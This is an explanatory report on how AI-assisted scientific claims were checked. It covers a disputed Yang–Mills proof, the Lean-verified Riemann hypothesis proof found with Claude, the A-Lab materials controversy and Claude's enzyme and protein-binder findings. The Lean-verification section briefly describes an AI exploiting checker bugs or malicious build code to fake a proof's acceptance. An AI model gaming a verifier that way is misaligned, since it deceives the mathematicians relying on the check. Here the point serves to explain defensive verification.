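The committee had declared itself satisfied by 10 November. Its members had checked that the Lean theorem matched the problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Their approval therefore added little evidence, beyond the Lean check, that the written argument was sound.

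Keeping the manuscript secret became harder to justify once the Lean code was public. Woit reported in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that within hours, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations from the code. AGMAI had already called for immediate release. The committee later defended the delay by comparing it to a preprint server's checks before posting a paper. A reader of Woit's blog replied that preprint servers do not publish extraordinary titles and abstracts while withholding the papers. This is a good reply because OpenAI had already announced the result publicly.

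Woit describes the manuscript's eventual release in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. By December 2026, outsiders could therefore read both the proof and the code, but they still disagreed about what the theorem established. Jaffe and Witten's official problem statement excludes what it calls weak existence unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. Physicists usually approximate the theory on a grid of points and then make the grid finer. A weak-existence argument shows that some sequence of these approximations approaches a limit, but not what the limit is like. Similarly, any endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a sequence that settles towards some value, but this fact alone does not identify the value. The limit of the grid theories might describe particles that do not interact at all.

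Woit argues that OpenAI proved only weak existence and therefore did not solve half of the Millennium problem. Mint reported that the committee judged the proof to have met the existence requirement. Witten called it a "very important milestone". The opinions of Witten and the committee carry weight because Witten and Jaffe wrote the exclusion. But a proof can be a milestone without meeting the terms of the prize. To settle the dispute, mathematicians will have to compare the properties in the Lean theorem with those the official statement requires.

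The proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. Witten found Balaban's programme very complex but saw no obvious obstacle in it, and thought that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. This makes the existence result easier to believe than a proof of the mass gap would be, since Witten knows of no comparable starting point for the mass gap.

OpenAI's other claims in the same announcement are less secure. It said it had proved the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force, and of "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory of all known particles. Woit describes the committee's assessments of this material as highly incomplete. He also says the proposed completion has no Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass. If he is right, even a correct proof would be about a different theory from the one OpenAI announced.

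## The Riemann hypothesis proof found with Claude, November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof. It was about 17 million lines of code, too long for anyone to have read in that time.

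### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any limit. For the first trillion whole numbers, the formula gives about 37.6 billion primes, an error of only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). Mathematicians wanted a guarantee that the error stays small for numbers too large to check by counting.

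In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected this error to the zeta function, which for numbers *s* above 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, for well-understood reasons. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of 1/2.

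Each of those other zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count. If a zero has real part *b*, its wave grows roughly as *x*^*b*, where *x* is the limit of the count. If *b* is always 1/2, the error for large *x* stays below √*x* × ln *x* / (8π), which is about 1.1 million when *x* is a trillion. A single zero with a real part of 0.6 would eventually push the error above this bound, so checking zeros one at a time can never prove the hypothesis.

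Anthropic had reported progress in August, when an unreleased version of Claude raised the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The company wrote then that it did not expect those techniques to lead to a full proof. On 6 October OpenAI claimed to have proved the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that the zeros all lie at least a fixed distance from the line with real part 1.

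Alpöge said the method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. These govern, for example, how evenly the primes are spread among the final digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called the general version "vastly more important" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Many published theorems assume one of the two hypotheses, so a correct proof makes them unconditional even if nobody understands the proof yet.

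### What Alpöge released

Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website, with 14 archives containing 175,187 Lean files. He published no proof written for human readers, because he thought an AI-written one would be unreadable "slop". In a footnote, he claimed to have tried anyway and "hit 250,000+ pages". Many news reports repeated the number as fact, but he said on 23 November that it was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

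The note describes the argument as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* roots, even when a root that occurs *m* times is counted *m* times. Constructing a polynomial of degree *d* with a root of multiplicity *m* at each of *N* points therefore proves that *N* is at most *d*/*m*, a limit that tightens as the multiplicity increases.

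Derivatives detect multiplicity, since a repeated root of a polynomial is also a root of its derivative. This method had no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, because differentiating a number such as 7 gives nothing useful. Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another with a different kind of symmetry. Each lift imitates multiplicity. According to the passage of the note quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude proposed bounding a sum over primes and their powers up to *X* with a chain of about √*X* lifts. If *X* is a trillion, the chain has about a million lifts.

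Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He also shared a timeline, running from 6 October to 16 November, that he said Claude had compiled. The evidence for this division of labour is his own account, and a Lean check cannot test who did what.

### Anthropic's interest and the timing

Anthropic sells Claude, so it had an obvious interest in a famous proof found with it. The company had also just held the largest stock-market flotation in history. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* dates the flotation to 19 November, the day before Alpöge's announcement. It raised 81 billion dollars and valued the company at 1.5 trillion, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic Staffer Claims AI Solved Riemann Hypothesis*. On the morning of the announcement, the shares were falling towards their offer price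 of 83 dollars.

Alpöge addressed this in the note. He had finished late on Sunday 15 November and messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask whether he could announce it. Mint (2026), relaying the Associated Press, links the question to the coming flotation. Alpöge wrote only that "there was a constraint to respect". He called the timing "horrible" and took responsibility for being unwilling to wait longer. He acknowledged "an obvious cynical view, to do with the timing", and said it was false.

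He posted the note without announcing it on social media, and Anthropic did not comment at first, according to Hindustan Times. The quiet release is some evidence in his favor, though a claim this famous needed no publicity campaign. His motives have no bearing on whether the theorem is true, since outsiders could check the files without trusting him or his employer. They matter more in judging his praise of Claude, which nobody outside the company could verify.

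### The four criteria

On 12 November, eight days before the announcement, the Lean expert Kevin Buzzard published four questions on his Xena Project blog for anyone told that a proof "is checked in Lean". The questions appear in Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on 21 November, answers the four questions in order. Because these criteria were public before the proof was, neither supporters nor sceptics could choose a standard to suit the result. In the cold fusion dispute, by contrast, defenders added requirements such as a loading threshold after other laboratories had reported null results.

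Buzzard first asked whether the formal statement matched the Riemann hypothesis. For example, the infinite sum for ζ(*s*) converges only when the real part of *s* is above 1, and the function has no zeros there. A version of the hypothesis limited to that region would be easy to prove but useless. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a one-line definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.

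He next asked whether the code compiled. It might have errors or missing files, or work only on its author's computer. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, an older checklist, therefore tells claimants to publish a complete project that specifies the exact versions of Lean and the libraries it needs. To test this, people ran Lean on Alpöge's files. Dozens compiled the library without errors, and all obtained the same raw proof file.

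The library's 175,187 files could have compiled without proving the Riemann hypothesis if, for example, one of them had redefined a symbol so that the theorem's statement meant something easier to prove. To check for this, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib, so Alpöge's code could not change its meaning. They compared that statement with his theorem using two independent tools, Comparator and the compare function of con-leche. Both comparisons showed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis.

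Buzzard's last question was whether the proof exploited a flaw in Lean. Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, has had bugs, and an AI that keeps changing its code until Lean accepts it could find one without anyone intending it. The communities therefore ran the proof through the official kernel and several other checkers, including some that outsiders had written in different programming languages, and all of them accepted it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in another.

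Different programs could still share a mistake in the logic they all implement. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. Most mathematics already depends on that assumption.

Malicious code was a separate danger because a Lean file can run programs while it compiles. A dishonest author could use this to try to interfere with the checker or fake a success message. To prevent this, the communities exported the finished proof to a file that contains definitions and logical steps but cannot run anything, and gave that file to the checkers. Even if hostile code had altered the export, the checkers would have accepted it only if it contained a valid proof of Mathlib's statement.

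### The independent checks

The joint statement certified only the proof of the original Riemann hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, also covered the generalized version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He printed Alpöge's five main theorems as they appear in Lean and explained why they express the two hypotheses. He also scanned all the files for anything that might introduce an unproved assumption.

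Andrew Sutherland at MIT rebuilt the library in isolation and got a byte-for-byte identical result, according to Xataka. He told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong was roughly zero. The table also includes checks of a shorter version of the proof, which appeared on 25 November.

| Version and checker | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original, Rubinstein | Full compile, list of axioms, Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independently written kernel | All 175,187 modules accepted; 1,484,729 declarations checked by nanoda; only Lean's three standard axioms |
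| Original, Sutherland | Isolated rebuild and several kernels | Identical export, accepted by every kernel |
| Shortened, Rubinstein | Full compile, list of axioms, and Comparator with six kernels | All 794 modules accepted; same three axioms; Comparator took five hours |
| Shortened, Sutherland | Comparator on two machines | Accepted on both |

The program nanoda checked every declaration, meaning every definition or theorem, that the five main theorems depend on. Xataka reports that this took 28 minutes on 80 threads running in parallel. A single thread would have needed about 37 hours.

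Rubinstein ran his first set of checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude Code only operated the checkers, so their results did not depend on an AI's opinion of the proof. Rubinstein published his scripts and a dated log so that others could repeat the work. The programmer Elliot Arledge separately rebuilt the library, listed its axioms and ran nanoda.

### The shortened proof

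Alpöge had predicted that others would simplify the argument "massively", and "likely immediately". On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a rewritten Lean proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length, and a readable edition has about 300,000.

At 50 lines a page, the original would fill about 340,000 pages and the compact edition about 1,500. A team of specialists could read the compact edition, although Lean code records every small step and seldom shows which ones are important.

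Sernau's version is a rewrite, so it is not an independent argument. It does make it even less likely that a hidden checker bug explains the result, because the bug would still have to affect the check after more than 99% of the code was removed.

Comparator normally runs code in a sandbox, which stops the code from affecting the rest of the computer. Waterloo's servers did not allow sandboxing, so Rubinstein ran Comparator without it. Sutherland ran it with the sandbox and got the same result, so the verification does not depend on Rubinstein's unprotected run.

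### Correctness without understanding

Buzzard, who took part in the verification, called the situation "ridiculous". He said mathematicians knew the proof was correct, "but we just don’t know what the proof is". Keating thought at first glance that it used "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof, in which readers had found many familiar ideas. James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much came from existing techniques.

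Alpöge could not fully explain the proof either. He wrote that he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". According to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), the main gap in his knowledge was in higher-rank automorphic forms, the highly symmetrical functions that the later steps rely on. He based his description of Claude's steps on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". He asked readers to rely on the Lean code if in doubt.

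He deserves credit for his candour, but mathematicians normally understand their proofs before persuading others that they are correct. Here, others could confirm the theorem before its author could explain it. Perelman, by contrast, could answer questions about his proof long before specialists accepted it.

Rubinstein began writing a guide with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The first draft, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide covers only the original zeta function and is meant to present the proof in the style of classical number theory.

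The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper limit on a weighted sum over primes and their powers, together with two estimates for Dirichlet characters (repeating patterns of numbers that sort whole numbers by their remainders). It proves the two estimates from published theorems, but only reduces the upper limit, which Rubinstein calls the main inequality, to 13 numbered hypotheses. The guide does not fully prove any of these hypotheses.

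The Lean code contains no unproved steps, so these gaps in the guide do not weaken the theorem. But the guide alone only outlines the argument for the Riemann hypothesis and does not yet prove it. The second draft also works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean code uses, which should help number theorists decide where to start. AI wrote much of the guide very quickly, so readers will have to check that its explanations match the code, as they did with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper.

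### Why one day was enough

The same kind of check took more than a decade for the proof of Kepler's conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced that proof in 1998, and after four years a panel of 12 referees could say only that it was 99% sure. Hales then worked on a version that a computer could check, a project that Xataka says lasted from January 2003 to August 2014. Alpöge and Claude had already written a computer-checkable version of their Riemann hypothesis proof before the announcement.

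Mathlib's definition also saved specialists most of the work of comparing the formal statement with the official problem, which they had to do for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The checkers already existed, so nobody had to invent a checking method or argue over whether it worked.

The proof files were public and could be checked with university servers and free software, so dozens of people could each verify the whole proof at the same time. Outsiders with the same equipment could not check OpenAI's Yang–Mills work while the company withheld its code.

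A human-written claim from the same week shows the value of the Lean code. HuffPost Greece's *Μαθηματικός έλυσε με το ΑΙ την άλυτη από αιώνες υπόθεση Riemann* reports that the researcher Alessandro Masullo published what he presented as an independent proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, without a computer-checked version. He says his 940-page manuscript has many problems and is far from ready. Specialists may need months to judge it, even though they now know the theorem is true.

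### Objections since the announcement

By early December, the published objections concerned the proof's presentation, and none identified an error. Critics complained that the original code was bloated and badly organised. Alpöge agreed: "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles." He said he should have cleaned it up but had run into unexpected technical difficulties. The shortened version addressed much of this complaint two days later.

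The mathematician Scott Armstrong criticised Alpöge's working habits. Alpöge replied that he had sometimes taken almost ten years to write up a theorem, even as a student, and hoped to be more responsible this time. Some readers took his apology for the joke about 250,000 pages as an admission that the proof was in doubt. He denied this and pointed out that the proof had passed verification days earlier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议*.

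Maynard had a different reservation. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he was "super excited" that somebody had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof had come from AI. Many mathematicians had expected a proof to require a new theory that would also explain why the hypothesis is true. The proof may contain such a theory, but checking each step by computer cannot show whether it does.

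### The Clay Institute's rules

The Riemann hypothesis is also a Millennium Prize problem. According to Freedom Bunker, the Clay Mathematics Institute considers a solution for the prize only after it has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and it has gained "general acceptance in the global mathematics community".

No journal had published a complete human-readable account by early December 2026. If the institute insists on one, the wait cannot end before December 2028. On 20 November, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave a 26% chance that the problem would be officially declared solved by the end of the year. That figure was a poor measure of whether the proof was correct, because under the prize rules even a perfect proof could not have won by then.

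The waiting period gives specialists time to find mistakes, which makes sense for a long written argument that few people can follow. It is harder to justify as a guard against logical errors when several independent checkers have accepted every step, but it could still give mathematicians time to understand the proof and decide how much credit belongs to Alpöge, to Claude and to earlier work.

The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the result "an announcement of historic significance". He told BBC News that the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, because "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

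## AI-generated claims that need a laboratory

Outsiders could confirm the Riemann proof within a day because they could download everything they had to test. If AI predicts a new material or finds an unknown enzyme system, somebody has to make the material or grow the organism before anyone can test the claim. Most recent discoveries made with AI have been in fields where verification is relatively fast, such as mathematics, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Outsiders can still check some laboratory claims without new experiments if the original group publishes its measurements.

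### The A-Lab's 41 new materials

In November 2023, a team in Berkeley, California, reported in Nature that a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*). The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of known and predicted crystals, which listed them as theoretical. Computers had already predicted hundreds of thousands of promising materials, and Nanowerk's *Meet the autonomous lab of the future* explains that the A-Lab was meant to speed up the slow work of finding out which ones could be made.

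The robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the products with X-rays. Software then decided whether each synthesis had worked and, if not, changed the recipe. Two more compounds, made with some human help, brought the total to 43.

The weak point was the interpretation of the X-ray measurements. A crystalline powder scatters X-rays most strongly at certain angles, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. To identify a product by Rietveld refinement, chemists calculate the pattern a proposed structure would produce and adjust details such as the spacing of the atoms until the calculated pattern fits the measured one. A good fit does not prove the structure is right, because different structures can have nearly identical patterns. Chemists also have to check whether known compounds would explain the peaks equally well.

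### Reading the X-ray patterns again

Seven chemists at Princeton and University College London made that check. One of them, Leslie Schoop, had also investigated LK-99. They posted a preprint on 8 January 2024, 40 days after the Nature paper appeared, and a journal published their analysis in March. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that none of the 43 materials was new.

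The chemists did not make any of the compounds. They took the X-ray patterns from graphs in the Nature paper's supplementary files. Their software had trouble following the green dots that marked the measurements, so they recovered the measurements by adding two other curves on each graph: the A-Lab's calculated curve and the difference between that curve and the data. The recovered data were poorer than the originals, but good enough for Rietveld refinement with the same program that the A-Lab had used. The chemists did not claim that their own fits were final.

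The A-Lab's team had classed 36 of the 43 materials as successes, meaning that the target made up more than half of the product by weight. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of them:

| Problem | Materials affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the data very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit was not the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted order | 24 |
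| The material was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The most common problem arises in crystals where two metals can occupy the same kind of position. The metals may alternate regularly, like the colours on a chessboard, or be scattered at random. The predicted compounds were regular, and many would have been new if the A-Lab had made them, but chemists already knew random versions of many of the same compounds.

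One example is Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide of magnesium and nickel. If the two metals were arranged regularly, the X-ray diffraction pattern should have an extra peak at about 21.1 degrees, and the A-Lab's pattern has none. The width of the crystal's repeating unit also fits a random mixture, in which it should change in proportion to the amount of nickel. The unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's figure was 4.203, which is 26% of the way from the first to the second, and nickel makes up 25% of the metal atoms in Mg₃NiO₄. The product was almost certainly an ordinary mixed oxide of a kind that chemists had studied for years.

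For some other materials, X-ray measurements could not show whether the A-Lab had made the predicted compound. Five of the targets were oxides of lead, antimony and a third metal. In the one containing tin, the predicted structure has the tin and antimony atoms in a regular arrangement, while the known structure has them arranged randomly. The two structures produce almost identical X-ray patterns because tin and antimony atoms scatter X-rays about equally. Leeman and colleagues therefore could not rule out the regular compound, but the A-Lab's team had no evidence that it was present. Other chemists had already described the random versions of these oxides in 1985 and 1986.

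### The correction of 2026

Nature published the Berkeley team's correction more than two years after the original paper. In *Author Correction*, dated 2026, the team wrote that it had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

The team conceded less about what the robots had made. It re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and reported that the A-Lab had reached the right conclusion for 36 of 40 materials, with the other four inconclusive. The team also dropped one compound that had mistakenly been included in the software's training data, which probably explains why the total is 40 instead of 41. Reviewers assessed the new analysis.

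This is hard to reconcile with the finding of problems in 35 out of 36 materials. The two counts cover different sets, and a material can be correctly identified without being new, but these differences explain only a few cases. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much a chemist can conclude from X-ray patterns alone, and resolving it would take other kinds of measurement. The critics were right about novelty, which had made the result famous.

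### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's biologists had asked Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its scientists gave only high-level direction.

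*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how about 950 agents searched a huge collection of genetic sequences for 21 hours. The agents found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on the best 20. One agent noticed that one of these genes was beside a long series of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long, and a second gene of unknown function. The researchers named the genetic system ART. Its repeats resemble those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

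Human scientists at Anthropic did all the laboratory work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found that when a virus carrying the system infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the repeats produced separate short pieces of RNA. That suggests the repeats have a function, but not what it is. The claim has several parts, and the evidence for them varies a great deal:

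| Part of the claim | Anthropic's evidence | How outsiders could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The repeats lie beside the enzyme's gene | DNA sequences | Search the same sequences |
| Infection produces short RNAs from the repeats | Laboratory experiments | Repeat the infection |
| The enzyme uses those RNAs | No direct test | Study the purified enzyme with the RNAs |
| The system could edit genes | None | Try to edit a gene with it |

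Anyone with the sequences can test the first part on a computer, but the other three need a laboratory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced "a molecular machine that we suspect could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly afterwards, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Amodei did call the finding preliminary when he described it to the UN Security Council that day. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, also called it preliminary and said that the results did not demonstrate gene editing.

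Parts of the system were already in the literature. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 Journal of Virology paper that described such an enzyme, and a stretch of noncoding DNA beside it, in a giant virus called MarsHill. Claude's contribution was to recognise the repeats and connect them with the enzyme and the neighbouring gene.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says he had made that connection too, and called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He also said his team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). His private Claude account included drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems. Recul's *Claude found a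 viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he could not prove it. He thinks the search more likely relied on more human direction and earlier knowledge than the company's description implies.

Yoon and colleagues cite the agents' session transcripts as evidence that Claude found the repeats by examining the DNA directly. The transcripts are good evidence of what happened during the search, but much weaker evidence of what the model had learned beforehand. The same difficulty arose in the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

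If Mestre found the pattern first, as he says, his work would also support the claim that it is real. But nobody outside his group could compare the two findings while his remained unpublished. In mid-October the system's purpose was still unknown, and Anthropic's preprint had not been peer reviewed. Outside scientists, including the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang, said the work deserved further study, but their comments were opinions and not attempts to replicate it.

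### Protein binders tested by outside laboratories

Claude's protein designs had a clearer test. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body. Designing a "binder", a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, usually takes a specialist weeks or months. Anthropic asked two of its models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, to design binders for 15 targets. The models chose where on each target to attach, ran specialised design programs published by other groups, and selected the most promising results. Each session was limited to 24 or 48 hours.

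Two companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and tested them. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) attached to their targets, compared with the 10 to 15% that Anthropic gives as typical. At least one design worked for 14 of the 15 targets. The exception was maltose-binding protein, for which none of the 90 designs was confirmed to work. Only Opus 4.8, the less capable model overall, succeeded with TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation.

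This is good evidence that the designs work, because the people who measured the binding had not designed the proteins. But it is not fully independent, because Anthropic commissioned the tests and published the results itself. Anthropic also still planned further measurements to confirm the success rate. False positives are possible too, because a sticky protein can seem to bind to anything. Anthropic left out a sixteenth target because clumping and stickiness made its results inconclusive.

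Anthropic does not give the dates of the tests, but says that laboratory validation of such designs still takes weeks. That is fast for biology, and it was possible because the claim was narrow and a standard test already existed, so the companies did not have to decide what would count as success. A protein that attaches to its target is still far from being a drug, and these tests did not cover safety or any effect in patients.

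### How many laboratory-weeks a claim takes

A laboratory-week here means one research group working on one claim for a week. Published accounts of LK-99 give dates and results but rarely the hours worked, so estimating the laboratory-weeks spent on it requires assumptions about the number of groups and the time each spent.

By 15 August 2023, 24 days after the LK-99 preprints, more than 15 laboratories had reported no superconductivity, so 15 groups is a reasonable minimum. Other accounts mention dozens of attempts, and the higher estimates below therefore assume 30 and 50 groups. The recipe needed three to four days in a furnace, and India's National Physical Laboratory reported on its first sample after nine days and on a better one a week later. One to three weeks per group therefore seems plausible. The estimates exclude theorists and amateurs.

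| Estimate | Groups | Weeks per group | Laboratory-weeks per claim | Groups fully occupied by ten claims a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 1 | 15 | 35 |
| Middle | 30 | 2 | 60 | 139 |
| High | 50 | 3 | 150 | 346 |

The last column is the number of laboratory-weeks multiplied by ten and divided by 4.33, the average number of weeks in a month. On the middle estimate, ten claims a month would permanently occupy about 139 groups. If the claims came from ten different fields, each field would have to give up about 14 groups, which a large field might manage. If they all concerned superconductors, the specialists would have little time for their own research.

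They would probably refuse long before that. Laboratories dropped other work for LK-99 because a room-temperature superconductor would have been historic and such claims were rare. A group that had already spent two weeks on each of five false alarms would have much less reason to start on a sixth, even if it was true.

Better coordination would reduce the work of testing claims, because most of the LK-99 laboratories followed the same incomplete recipe and learned much the same thing. If three well-chosen groups spent three weeks on each claim, ten claims a month would occupy only about 21 groups at a time. Choosing the groups would be difficult, though. In July 2023, nobody knew that the useful expertise for LK-99 would be in copper sulphide.

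Re-reading published data takes even less work. Even if both of the university groups that re-examined the A-Lab's patterns had worked full-time for all 40 days, they would have used about 11 laboratory-weeks on 43 materials, or roughly a quarter of a week each. This works only when the original measurements are public and detailed enough to reveal the mistake. It is also better for refuting claims than for confirming them, because a careful reader can find a fault in published data but cannot use the data to rule out a fault in how the original group prepared its samples.

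### Whether automated laboratories can supply the capacity

Robots can make samples faster than most people, but AI predicts far more materials than they can make. The A-Lab attempted 58 compounds in 17 days, or about 1,250 a year if it ran continuously. Google DeepMind's GNoME project had just predicted up to 2.2 million new stable crystals, which would take one laboratory nearly 1,800 years to try at that pace. *From prediction to realization* puts the number of AI-predicted structures made so far at only several hundred.

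More robotic laboratories would narrow that gap, but making samples was not the problem in Berkeley. Leeman and colleagues were impressed that robots could take over the laborious steps. They attributed the failure to the automatic reading of the X-ray patterns, which they judged not yet reliable, and to predictions that ignored random arrangements of atoms.

LK-99 would have exposed the same weakness. The published recipe should give a product that is about 63% LK-99 by weight. That would count as a successful synthesis under the A-Lab's rule, even though the rest of the product includes the copper sulphide that misled the Korean team. The A-Lab as described also measured only X-ray patterns, so it could not have tested resistance or magnetism.

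Newer AI models may be better at interpreting measurements. In August 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from a contract laboratory's analysis of a chemical sample. Claude calculated a purity of 96.4% in 19 minutes. The laboratory had found 96.33%, and its finished report had taken four days, partly because other work came in between. In a separate measurement, Claude first reported that four peaks had disappeared after a follow-up test, then checked its work and corrected the number to two. These results are encouraging, but they come from one routine sample of a single, fairly pure compound. The A-Lab's software had to interpret unfamiliar mixtures of solids, where the main risk was mistaking a known material for a new one.

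Automated laboratories also produce claims of their own. At the A-Lab's original rate of 41 reported successes in 17 days, one laboratory would announce more than 70 new materials a month. Re-reading the X-ray patterns alone, at a quarter of a laboratory-week per material, would occupy four or five groups full time. Automated laboratories would reduce the burden on other laboratories only if their operators ruled out known compounds before announcing new ones.

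For now, the best evidence of spare capacity comes from the protein binders, where two companies tested more than a thousand designs for a single client. Similar services could test many more such AI-generated claims if somebody pays. They would be much less useful for a claim like ART, because nobody yet knows what the system does, so there is no standard test to order.
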